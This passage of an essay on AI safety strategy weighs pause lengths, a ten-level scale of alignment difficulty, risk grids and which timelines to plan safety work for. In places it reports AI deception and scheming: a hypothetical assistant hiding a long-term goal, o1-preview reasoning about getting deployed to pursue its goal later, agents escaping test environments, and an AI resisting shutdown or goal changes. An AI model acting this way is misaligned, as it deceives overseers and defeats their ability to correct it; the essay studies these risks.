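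People who think alignment is extremely hard tend to want a longer pause, and for different purposes. One commenter wanted to use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The writer replied that raising intelligence substantially across the whole population would take at least 40 years, even if everything went very quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, until development can continue without catastrophic risk. The agreement would limit the size of training runs and track chips, while leaving current safe uses of AI available.

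### Could less careful developers catch up?

In Gan's racing model, one lab's restraint achieves little because its rivals keep racing. An agreement between countries has a similar weakness if somebody can evade it. Astral Codex Ten considers what would happen if China secretly trained military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors could not find. The AI Futures Project calculates that this effort would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so it would not undermine a ten-year pause but might undermine a thirty-year one.

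Training also gets cheaper. If AI that now requires a data centre the size of a city could one day be trained on a university's computers, inspectors would have far too many places to check. Alexander thinks governments could delay this with little sacrifice, but that preventing it altogether might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

A new algorithm could bring that moment much closer. Another commenter on *AI 2040* expected researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted the law to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other. A writer of the scenario replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one reply to a similar worry is that huge jumps from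 new designs, at far less than frontier computing power, have historically been rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but past rates may be a poor guide if millions of expert-level AI systems are looking for such a design.

The plan's openness could help a secret project, which could read the same publications as everyone else, though Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* suggests in its subtitle that transparency would let people "learn what's scary and stop doing that". The AI Futures Project hopes that companies will invest less in new algorithms if they have to give them away. According to a commenter, one of the scenario's writers has since conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation rather than openness.

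Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal might collapse. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the two countries in the AI deal should plan to get what they need from it within a decade or two.

### Other dangers during a long pause

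Humanity could also destroy itself in some other way before it builds the AI that might have prevented this. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander made up rough numbers for this risk over a 30-year pause. He gives a 5% chance to each of three outcomes: people destroy themselves with biological weapons, they do so with nuclear weapons, or society declines into oblivion. If the three are independent, the combined chance is about 14%. Spread evenly over the 30 years, that is roughly half a percentage point a year, or 5 points over a decade.

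Judged on survival alone, a thirty-year pause is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 14 percentage points, which would reduce Alexander's 20% estimate to about 6%. He still thinks such a pause would probably do more good than harm, partly because it might also prevent lesser disasters such as a dictatorship. He calls pauses of about five years "no-brainers".

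Combining his numbers with Gan's gives a rough estimate of how long a pause should last. If AI risk at full speed is 75%, the first year of a pause lowers it by 35 percentage points and raises other risks by about half a point. Further delay is no longer worthwhile after a little over five years. If safety research produces knowledge half as fast, the best pause length rises to about nine and a half years. If the starting risk is 20% and knowledge accumulates at Gan's original rate, the best length is under four years.

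All of these pause lengths depend on the assumption that safe AI would end the other dangers as soon as it arrived. They also depend on Gan's rate of learning, which Alexander would probably reject as too optimistic because he expects a pause to help alignment only a little. Someone who thinks research on today's systems teaches very little would see less benefit in any pause.

### How likely is a good pause?

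Alexander's 40% covers the whole period before the point of no return. He is much less hopeful about an attempt now. He estimates that if the United States decided today to seek a pause and approached China, there would be a 15% chance of the talks producing one that satisfied both governments and most people who work on AI safety.

He notes two points in favour of a deal: Chinese leaders have expressed concern about AI, and a country in second place gains from almost anything that gives it more time. But he also notes that Washington's China experts consider Beijing a very difficult negotiating partner, and he expects the Trump administration to handle the talks badly. Methods of checking compliance may have unnoticed flaws, or leaders may not trust them. His later figure is higher because an AI disaster, growing public alarm or a different American government could change the politics.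 He thinks a good pause could provide 20 to 50 extra years, though the two countries might not need them all.

Alexander's 40% is at least twice the AI Futures Project's 5% to 20%, but it covers any well-designed pause. The lower figure covers only the AI Futures Project's own plan or something close to it, which also involves open research, shared access to AI and a way to destroy new data centres.

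Both estimates depend on American leaders seeing AI safety and relations with China as one problem. A reader of *AI 2040* doubted that they would, since politicians usually treat the two as separate issues. He also thought the scenario had overlooked the simpler option of a government takeover of AI companies in response to public anger at them.

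## How do timelines and alignment difficulty combine in an estimate of risk?

The amount of risk an extra year removes depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training is enough to make superhuman AI safe, developers will probably manage even with little time. If alignment is close to impossible, a few more years won't be enough. Extra time matters most between those extremes, where developers could solve the problem but might not finish in time. People with the same timelines can therefore disagree widely about the risk, and even people who agree on the risk can disagree about whether a pause would lower it.

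### A scale of alignment difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic said that his colleagues considered easy, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for the difficulty of alignment, without committing to one. They hoped to make progressively harder scenarios survivable. Olah's informal scale compared alignment to projects ranging from building a steam engine to solving P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics.

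Sammy Martin, who researches AI governance, turned this into a more detailed scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level is defined by the methods that would suffice to align an AI powerful enough to reduce the danger from other AI, for example by doing alignment research or strengthening computer security. Higher levels build on the methods of lower ones.

| Level | What would be enough |
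|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the AI a plainly harmful goal |
| 2 | Careful training on people's ratings of the AI's outputs |
| 3 | The same, with feedback from AI to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | Methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Such supervision, improved by AI that helps with the research |
| 6 | Such supervision, plus tools that detect deception inside the model |
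| 7 | Experiments on dangerous models that developers can still contain |
| 8 | A theory that predicts how models will behave, because experiments would come too late or be too dangerous |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models |
| 10 | Nothing |

From level 4 upwards, good behaviour in tests is no longer good evidence of alignment. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up to the scale, gives the example of an assistant asked about the effects of an economic policy. At level 4, the assistant may give the answer its overseer would like, because nobody can check it soon. At level 6, it has a hidden long-term goal and answers honestly because it would lose people's trust if a lie later came to light, so a test that catches the level 4 assistant would miss it.

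Martin suspects the difficulty jumps between levels 5 and 6, and again between 7 and 8. In 2023 he put the methods companies were using between levels 2 and 3. He thought more capable models might need methods from higher levels, so developers would have to keep their methods ahead of what each new model required. A fast takeoff would give them less time to do that.

By 2024 nobody had seen a failure from level 4 or above outside a constructed test. In one test, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that it should choose an answer that would get it deployed so that it could pursue its goal later, but the testers had told it to put that goal above everything else. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face and escaped from test environments in unstaged incidents. Those incidents don't establish which level applies, because an agent can break out of a sandbox to complete a task without having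 a hidden long-term goal.

### Why time matters most in the middle

According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, alignment takes much more effort to achieve and verify with each step up the difficulty scale. High scores on honesty tests may be enough to verify it at low levels, but at high levels even long, realistic simulations combined with probes of the model's internal activity could give false confidence.

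Suppose developers have reached level 3 when the gap begins. Level 4 takes them 3 months, and each further level takes twice as long as the last. They reach level 5 after 9 months, level 6 after 21, level 7 after 45 and level 8 after 93. They would therefore reach level 5 in a one-year gap and level 7 in a five-year gap. The extra four years change the outcome only if developers need level 6 or 7.

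Help from AI could shorten all these times. Martin accounts for this by rating the problem according to how hard it is to align the AI that does the research. If level 4 methods could align an AI that then carried out the level 6 work, the problem would count as level 4. This is close to Alexander's argument about automated researchers. It also means that two people can place alignment at different levels only because they disagree about how much help to expect from AI.

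Even when alignment is easy, a short gap does some harm. At levels 1 to 3, developers can correct faults much as they debug ordinary software, with incident reports and quick fixes, if progress is slow enough for them to keep up. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), which Martin co-wrote, adds that defence usually takes longer than attack. One attacker with a working tool can act before a whole society has adopted better computer security.

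Developers could also fail at an easy problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, does not expect them to fail if all they have to do is train away faults that are easy to detect. One critic replied that they are not capable of even that unless companies and governments start to take the danger more seriously.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* warns that if alignment is very hard, even years or decades of intense research might not be enough. Extra time could make matters worse if developers spent it on methods that were too weak, because those methods would make a misaligned model look safe and more useful to customers. A few more years might still help people demonstrate how hard the problem is and build support for stopping. A delay of several decades can be valuable even where a short one is not, because researchers might find a fundamentally better approach.

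### How people at different points reason

The best-known risk estimates refer to different events and make different assumptions.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | 50% | The first AI systems past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | Companies do only as much for safety as ordinary commercial incentives encourage |
| Alexander, same essay | 20% | The same | Companies continue their present safety effort |
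| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Human extinction | No aggressive policy response in the near term |
| Shlegeris, in 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover | Companies deploy very powerful AI within ten years, after following a plan he described |
| Shlegeris, in 2026 | About 35% | AI takeover within ten years | None stated |

Alexander's 20% is the chance that AI sets out to eliminate humanity. If it does not, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way to superintelligence. The combined figure is 20% + (30% × 80%), or 44%. Someone comparing his estimate with a survey about "extinction or permanent disempowerment" should probably use a number closer to 44% than to 20%.

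The automated researchers and deception probes in Alexander's most likely scenario correspond to levels 5 and 6, where time matters a lot. He gives a 20-point difference in risk between a strong, unhurried alignment team and a weak, rushed one. If the two were equally likely and his 20% risk estimate were the average, the risk would be 10% with the strong team and 30% with the weak one. Part of that difference reflects the team's quality and resources rather than time.

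MIRI's risk estimate depends almost entirely on the difficulty of alignment. MIRI expects training to produce unreliable substitutes for the goals developers intend. Evolution selected humans for having surviving offspring, for example, but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped them survive until they invented junk food. An AI that is good at long, difficult tasks must also be good at getting past obstacles, and people who try to shut it down or change its goals would be obstacles. Developers might therefore be unable to correct a powerful AI after discovering that it has the wrong goals.

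That argument belongs at about level 8 or 9. MIRI does not treat alignment as impossible, because it believes that better ways of building AI exist in principle. But it sees them as a long-term hope, and considers success extraordinarily unlikely if anyone builds superhuman AI within a decade. On this argument, a gap of three years instead of one would make little difference, so MIRI asks for a halt.

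Shlegeris is nearer the middle. In the plan he described in 2023, AI helps people judge the work of other AI, and testers put models in situations that look like real opportunities to cause a catastrophe. These methods correspond roughly to levels 4 and 5. He estimated a 10% to 20% chance of takeover even if companies followed the plan, called that risk unacceptable, and said the plan was meant for fairly dire circumstances. He thought coordination might reduce the risk to about 1%.

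Much of that reduction would come from time. Shlegeris said he would feel substantially safer if companies automated research and development over a decade instead of a year. He also wanted much stronger evidence that the systems were safe, so the fall to 1% would not come from time alone. His colleague Greenblatt's estimates, which range from 7% to 75% depending on political will, also best fit the view that alignment is difficult but achievable.

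Barak, who expects each model to be better aligned than the last, puts most weight on learning from experience. According to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, people like Barak disagree with Yudkowsky about whether having only one attempt at superhuman AI makes disaster very likely, say above 80%, despite everything developers learn on the way. Shah points out that Yudkowsky can consistently believe that experiments on weaker models are very valuable and that developers will not get enough of them, although people sometimes describe him as thinking such experiments teach nothing.

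On this account, a longer gap gives developers more models to learn from, and the difficulty level determines how much of what they learn still applies to the next model. An extra generation of models could help a great deal at level 5, but at level 8 it might teach developers almost nothing they could rely on.

Like Alexander, Shah sees a reason AI might not speed up this learning much. He doubts that training AI to do some kinds of alignment research is as easy as training it to do software engineering.

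### A worked example

A simple grid shows how the two assumptions combine. The risk estimates in it are invented. "Hard" means hard but solvable, roughly levels 6 and 7.

| | Long gap | Short gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 2% | 10% |
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 90% |

The total risk is the average of the four cells, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a short gap and a 30% chance that alignment is hard. If the two are independent, the total is

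(0.35 × 2%) + (0.35 × 10%) + (0.15 × 40%) + (0.15 × 90%) = 23.7%.

They may not be independent. Let *j* be the chance that alignment is hard and the gap is also short. With the other probabilities fixed, the total becomes

17.4% + 0.42*j*.

| Chance that alignment is hard and the gap is short (*j*) | Chance that alignment is hard if the gap is short | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19.5% |
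| 15% (independent) | 30% | 23.7% |
| 25% | 50% | 27.9% |

The 0.42 comes from the difference between the two rows. A short gap adds 50 percentage points of risk if alignment is hard but only 8 if it is easy, a difference of 42 points. If a short gap added the same amount in both rows, the total risk would not depend on whether short gaps and hard alignment tended to occur together.

In this grid, beliefs about difficulty matter more than beliefs about the gap. If the two are independent, raising the chance of hard alignment by ten points adds 5.9 points to the total, compared with 2.1 for the same increase in the chance of a short gap. Good evidence about difficulty would therefore improve the estimate more than good evidence about the gap, though it is also harder to get.

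People with very different beliefs can reach similar totals. A second person might give alignment an 80% chance of being easy and a 20% chance of being nearly impossible, and put the risk in the nearly impossible case at 97% after a long gap and 99% after a short one. This person's total is 24.4%, almost the same as the first person's 23.7%. But if both learned that the gap would certainly be long, the first person's estimate would fall to 13.4% and the second's only to 21%. The first person therefore has good reason to want more time, while the second has much less reason to want a few extra years and might prefer to find out whether alignment is possible at all.

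Planning for the most likely case would also be a mistake. In the first person's grid, alignment is probably easy, but the hard cases account for 82% of the total risk.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* recommends a policy for each combination of alignment difficulty and arrival date of AI that can replace any remote worker. If alignment is moderately hard, it suggests that international regulation may work if such AI is more than 20 years away, but it favours either a project led by the United States and its allies or a global moratorium if it is less than five years away. If alignment is very hard, a moratorium becomes the main option unless the timeline is long.

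Those recommendations assume that the planner knows which case applies. A commenter objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, because misalignment would do so much more harm than delay. Martin agreed that averaging over the uncertainty would make a moratorium look better than it does in the paper. He also warned that if alignment is feasible, a half-successful moratorium would be the worst result, since careful developers could lose their lead to reckless ones before building any defences.

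### Are short gaps and hard alignment linked?

When AGI arrives could affect both the gap and the difficulty of alignment. If it comes soon, developers will probably build it from language models like today's, which may be easier to align because they start by learning from human writing. An early takeoff is also likely to be faster, for the reasons given earlier. Short gaps would then tend to occur with easier alignment, as in the 5% row of the table.

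How hard alignment is could depend heavily on the kind of model. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests that a level 3 method might be enough for a plain language model but fail for an equally capable system trained mainly by trial and error. Systems of several language models that divide up a task and write down their reasoning may also be easier to oversee than one large model that does everything internally. A decade before that article, the most promising route to AGI seemed to be systems that combined trial-and-error learning with search, which the article considers harder to align. If AGI takes decades to arrive, the most promising route could change again.

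The grid can be used to estimate how large this advantage would have to be. Suppose early arrival raises the chance of a short gap from 40% to 60%, and that difficulty and gap length are independent once the arrival date is known. This 20-point increase is offset if early arrival also lowers the chance of hard alignment by only about seven points, from 33.5% to 26.5%.

That advantage may already be shrinking. Companies are training their language models more heavily on rewards, and GPT-6 Astra can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An AGI built in 2028 might therefore have fewer of the properties that make earlier models reassuring. Shah is less worried that reward training will make models' written reasoning unreadable. He has seen no good evidence that typical amounts of it do so by default, and said that unreadable reasoning at OpenAI alone would not convince him.

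Forethought accepts that today's models may have an advantage but still thinks takeover risk is probably lower on longer timelines. It expects a slower takeoff, more people working on the problem by then, and further progress in fields such as mathematics and computer security that would help them. Its judgment covers everything that changes with a later date, so we can't infer from it whether alignment itself would be easier or harder.

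Short gaps and hard alignment could be linked. In what Nate Soares calls a "sharp left turn", an AI suddenly becomes much more capable and general, and the methods that worked on its predecessors stop working. This would shorten the gap and put alignment at level 8 or above. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* treats as a separate case a gap that is short because AI does a rapidly growing share of the research. Progress could then be very fast in calendar time while each model still resembled the one before it.

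It is reasonable to start by treating timelines and alignment difficulty as independent, since the evidence does not clearly favour a link in either direction. This assumption affects the risk estimate less than the disagreement about difficulty does. In the grid, the two linked cases differ by about eight points, while Alexander and MIRI are at least 70 points apart.

Anyone filling in such a grid also has to avoid counting time twice. If someone rates alignment as hard because companies will have only a year, that rating already includes the short gap, so they should not raise the risk again because of it. It is safer to define difficulty by the work or methods required, as Martin's scale does, and to ask separately whether there will be time for them.

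### Do people fit one belief to the other?

Beliefs about alignment seem to come in groups. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes two camps. One thinks that AI will need very elaborate training and oversight, and that only extremely powerful AI could make the world safe. The other thinks that simpler training and more modest help from AI, such as automated computer security, would be enough. The article argues that this grouping makes some sense, because people who think alignment is hard also expect other developers to produce more misaligned AI, and so want stronger protection against it.

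Other beliefs are grouped together with less justification. Martin complains that people who think an AI race would be very dangerous tend to play down the threat from authoritarian states, while those who take that threat seriously tend to assume alignment will be fairly easy. He calls this a mistake because the danger of a race and the hostility of a rival are separate questions. Similarly, someone who already supports a pause might be too quick to accept short timelines and hard alignment, and someone who works at an AI company might be too quick to accept short timelines and easy alignment.

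Each side has accused the other of this kind of reasoning. Yudkowsky has written that his opponents misinterpret the idea of having only one attempt because it is so damaging to their position. Shah replied that most of those people plainly understood the idea and disagreed with him about its consequences. Shlegeris's example is more useful because it is about himself. He admitted that a 10% to 20% risk had come to seem low to him, partly because his estimate used to be much higher and partly because he spent so much time arguing with people whose estimates were higher still.

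The survey evidence is limited. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety answered questions before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Their median date for AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, was 2033.

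People in the survey who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines would account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no relationship.

Who attended could also have affected the result. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety unless they also think the danger is great. People with long timelines and low risk estimates would then be missing, which would make the correlation weaker among attendees than in a broader group. One attendee also said, when commenting on the results, that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views.

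The organisers did not ask about the length of the gap or the difficulty of alignment, so the answers cannot show whether people adjust one belief to match the other. A better survey would first ask each person for an overall risk estimate. It would then ask for the chance of a short gap, the chance that alignment is hard given a short gap and given a long one, and the risk under each of the four combinations of gap length and difficulty. If someone's overall estimate were far from the weighted average implied by their later answers, they would have to decide which of their numbers they believed.

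## Which timelines should safety work be planned for?

Someone who has filled in such a grid still has to decide which cases to work on. That depends on how likely each timeline is and how much their effort would change the outcome if that timeline turned out to be right. Arrival forecasts give only the likelihood, not the second quantity, which Forethought calls leverage in its rough note of January 2026.

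The expected benefit of planning for a timeline is its probability multiplied by how much the work could achieve if that timeline is right. Suppose someone puts a 20% chance on AGI by the end of 2027 and could achieve five times as much in that case as in the later ones. Work aimed at 2027 then has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work aimed at later dates, so they should prepare for 2027 even though they think AGI will probably come later.

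### The case for short timelines

If AI research is fully automated within a year or two, the people already working on safety will have to do most of the work. By 2040, governments and many more researchers will probably have joined them, so one person's work will matter less. The risk of AI takeover is probably also higher on a short timeline. Someone who prepares for an early arrival can change plans if AI comes late, but someone who prepares for 2040 can't recover the lost time if it comes early.

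*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) takes a different view, but one commenter on the essay defends planning for short timelines. The commenter, who put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, argued that an early arrival is easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. The commenter also argued that work done for short timelines usually stays useful on longer ones, more so than work done for long timelines does on shorter ones.

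High risk does not guarantee high leverage, though, because another researcher may change very little if failure is almost certain.

Some work also has to start early because it grows over time. The effective altruism movement, which supplies many of the people and much of the money in AI safety, has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a group that starts in 2027 would be two to six times as large by 2035. But growth can reverse. A footnote in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum copy of Forethought's note, puts the money committed to the movement in 2021 at $46 billion. More than a third of that came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed.

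### Forethought's three scenarios

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, who wrote the note, compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development.

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, perhaps a different company or a government project | The US or China, about equally likely |
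| Takeoff | Fast, driven mainly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| State of the world | Much like today, with no binding international agreement | Governments and firms have had a decade to get used to AI | AI is part of most of the economy |
| Safety researchers | Plenty of money but too little time to spend it | More people, money and knowledge | Better understanding, perhaps less influence over the leading projects |

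Forethought separates two ways to do good in each scenario:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × probability of avoiding a takeover

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would be good, and improving the future, for instance by making an AI-assisted coup harder, is worth more if people are likely to survive. Forethought thinks takeover is less likely on longer timelines, which favours work on improving the future. To use invented numbers, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% on a short timeline and 85% on a long one, the same improvement would be worth about 40% more on the long one. Forethought is unsure whether people could achieve larger improvements on long timelines, because they would understand the problem better but might have less access to whoever was building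 the AI.

For takeover work, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
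| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains with people who disagree | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

On these figures, the future is worth roughly 30% to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. Forethought also estimates that it is worth 55% to 90% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2045 one, but the upper end comes from an arithmetic error. Forethought gives Taylor's last product as 0.14, while her inputs multiply to 0.157. The corrected range is about 60% to 75%.

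### The break-even rule

Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. Taylor's numbers imply that they should work on the 2027 case instead only if they could cut the risk in that case by more than 1.29 points. MacAskill's numbers raise the threshold to 1.54 points. Under both estimates, the researcher should work on the 2027 case if they could cut its risk by two points, but not if they could cut it by only 1.2.

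That comparison treats the two dates as equally likely. If they are not, the reduction needed on the 2027 timeline, for each point on the 2035 one, is

(probability of 2035 / probability of 2027) × (value on 2035 timelines / value on 2027 timelines).

With a value ratio of 1.4, someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 needs 2.8 points, while someone who thinks it is half as likely needs 0.7. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast, in which a superhuman AI researcher is likely during 2027, would be nearer 0.7. The difference in probability can easily matter more than the 30% to 50% difference in value.

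The rule also assumes that work aimed at one date does nothing for the other. Suppose one project cuts the risk by 1 point in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2035, and another cuts it by 1.2 points in 2035 only. With equal probabilities and a value ratio of 1.4, the first scores 1 + 0.84 = 1.84 and the second 1.68. Without the carry-over, the first would score only 1. The answer therefore depends partly on the commenter's claim that short-timeline work stays useful, but that claim is an impression, and nobody has measured the effect.

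### How far to trust the estimate

China surprised Taylor and MacAskill more than any other input. They had expected the future to look better on longer timelines, until they considered how much more likely China would be to lead. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead no rival could resist, on the 2027 timeline, 30% on the 2035 timeline and 50% on the 2045 timeline. She assumes about a 50% chance that such a Chinese lead would give fewer than 20 people control of nearly everything. For an American lead, she puts that risk at 22%, 10% and 7% on the three timelines.

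Changing these figures alone does not reverse the preference for 2035 over 2027. If China's chance of such a lead in 2035 were 50% instead of 30%, and America's chance fell by the same amount, Taylor's ratio would fall from about 1.3 to 1.2. If China's chance were 10%, the ratio would rise to 1.4. The ratio would also be about 1.4 if a Chinese lead were no more likely than an American one to concentrate power.

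China may also affect the rows on values and reflection, which account for most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 but are the least certain. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last row. Without that row, the advantage of the 2035 timeline falls to 19% for Taylor and 30% for MacAskill. Taylor's preference would reverse if she put the row's 2035 figure at 42% instead of 55%. Both concede that they might have reached the opposite result on a different day.

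The comparison with China also depends on what the United States will be like. Taylor's estimate of the American risk is less than half as high for 2035 as for 2027, because she expects a slower takeoff and a better prepared world. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Rob Wiblin, Ord says it is very hard to know what state America will be in after several more presidencies.

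The estimate also depends on Taylor and MacAskill's moral assumptions that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that any future after an AI takeover is worth zero. Someone who mainly wants people to survive would keep only the row on other catastrophes, which hardly changes between 2027 and 2035. Their break-even figure is about one, so they should plan for whichever timeline lets them reduce the risk most, after allowing for its probability.

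### Researchers and funders

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass the break-even test for 2027. On a short timeline, people who already understand the problem are scarce because there is too little time to train others.

Forethought advises funders, by contrast, to plan for dates closer to 2035. Safety donors with stakes in AI companies could be very rich by 2027, but Forethought doubts that they could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars so quickly. With more time, they could build organisations gradually. A slower takeoff might also let them pay for large numbers of human-level AI systems to do research, which would need no recruiting or training. Forethought also advises people who want to improve the future beyond preventing AI takeover to plan for timelines of more than ten years.

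The advice for researchers has narrowed since January 2026. Nearly half the time between then and the end of 2027 has passed, so a newcomer who needs a year's training would finish just as the 2027 scenario ended. Experienced researchers also have less time to act on that scenario, although it has become more probable.

### Which measures fit which timeline

Each measure has to pay off before AI becomes powerful enough to make it irrelevant.

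| Measure | Time it needs | Timeline it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans that use existing techniques | Little, because the techniques are ready | Short |
| New rules inside AI companies | Little, if the company's leaders agree | Short |
| Security against the most capable thieves | More than two or three years, by Hobbhahn's estimate | Medium, although developers need it on a short one too |
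| A book that changes people's minds | About five years, according to Ord | Medium or long |
| Recruiting school and university students | Years of training | Medium or long |
| Backing candidates for junior political office | Long enough for them to rise | Medium or long |
| A strong AI safety field in China | Probably long, according to Forethought | Medium or long |
| Treaties and new international institutions | Usually years | Medium or long |

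Ord warns against dropping slow projects too readily. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the pace of science, and he puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps 80% of its expected value. Even a project that loses half its value is worth choosing if, before that loss, it would do more than twice as much good as the best quick alternative. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

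The 80% figure is probably too high for projects that keep growing, such as a new research field. If AI arrives in year six, the field will have had one useful year instead of twenty.

Slow research might also help if AI comes early. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that unfinished theory can still guide the AI systems that take over alignment work. Nesov gives the example of decision theory, where people who have made partial progress can tell an AI more precisely what to develop. This works only if the AI can do such research well, and the experiments with automated researchers showed that current agents struggle when they have no score to improve.

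More time helps treaties partly because negotiators have to invent ways to check compliance. Ord's example is the Cold War agreement to destroy nuclear bombers, in which each side sawed its aircraft in half and left the pieces where the other could see them. He thinks people dismiss verification for AI after far too little thought. He also thinks mass unemployment could one day make slowing AI popular with voters, which would allow measures that look infeasible now.

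Another view is that most of this sorting is unnecessary. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that a strong intervention should not depend on small changes in the forecasts, and Wentworth reached a similar conclusion about alignment research. That is sensible when a forecast moves by a few months, but current forecasters disagree by at least as much as the difference between a 20% and a 70% chance that AI arrives within five years. A five-year project would keep 80% of its expected value in the first case and only 30% in the second.

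### Did short timelines make governance plans obsolete?

*The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, January 2025) claimed that recent events would "render many existing AI governance strategies obsolete". These included short timelines, Donald Trump's return to the presidency and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. LintzA advised people to discount heavily any plan that needed several years, and doubted that work with European governments or a strict national law in America would achieve much.

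As of 2026, the United States still has no binding national law that limits the speed of AI development, which supports part of this. But within about three years of Anthropic's first safety framework, state and European laws were drawing on such frameworks. Abandoning that work in 2023 because AGI might arrive by 2026 would have been a mistake.

Three years is still too long for someone who expects automated AI research in 2027. The voluntary White House accord was reached much faster, but it commits the companies to much less. If timelines are short, new legislation seems unlikely to be ready in time, while quick, weak agreements still seem feasible, and governments could strengthen them if they get more time.

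### Drastic steps that depend on a date

Some measures are justified only if AGI is very close. Kannegieter (2024) made this point in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the free world's survival was at stake. If leaders believe a race will settle the world's future within three years, they can excuse almost anything to win it. Kannegieter's examples include nationalising AI companies, restricting foreign researchers and banning certain large models. If AGI is another decade away, these steps might be unnecessary and could damage the cooperation that safety research needs.

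His technical reasons for doubting 2027 have aged badly. He argued that language models cannot reason, which is hard to maintain now that they complete research tasks that take people hours. His argument about policy does not depend on those reasons. Suppose a drastic step brings a benefit *B* if AGI arrives by a certain date and does harm *C* if it does not. With probability *p* of arrival by then, the step is worthwhile only if

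*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

At *p* = 50%, the benefit has to exceed the harm. At 10%, it has to be more than nine times as large.

This also limits the claim that people can adapt short-timeline plans later. A researcher can change topics, but a government may find it hard to return a company it has taken over or to rebuild trust with a rival. Ord adds that people who name an early year for AI's arrival may lose credibility when that year passes, just when the later arrival makes their advice useful. A temporary pause is easier to reverse, though it also has drawbacks.

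Ord compares the problem to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it should also start on earthworks that would take years to finish. He wants somebody to prepare for each plausible date, but doesn't think each person has to prepare for all of them. He thinks people who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it. He also thinks governments give early dates too little attention. AI safety specialists may give them too much, but he is unsure because it is hard to know how their work as a whole is divided between early and late dates.
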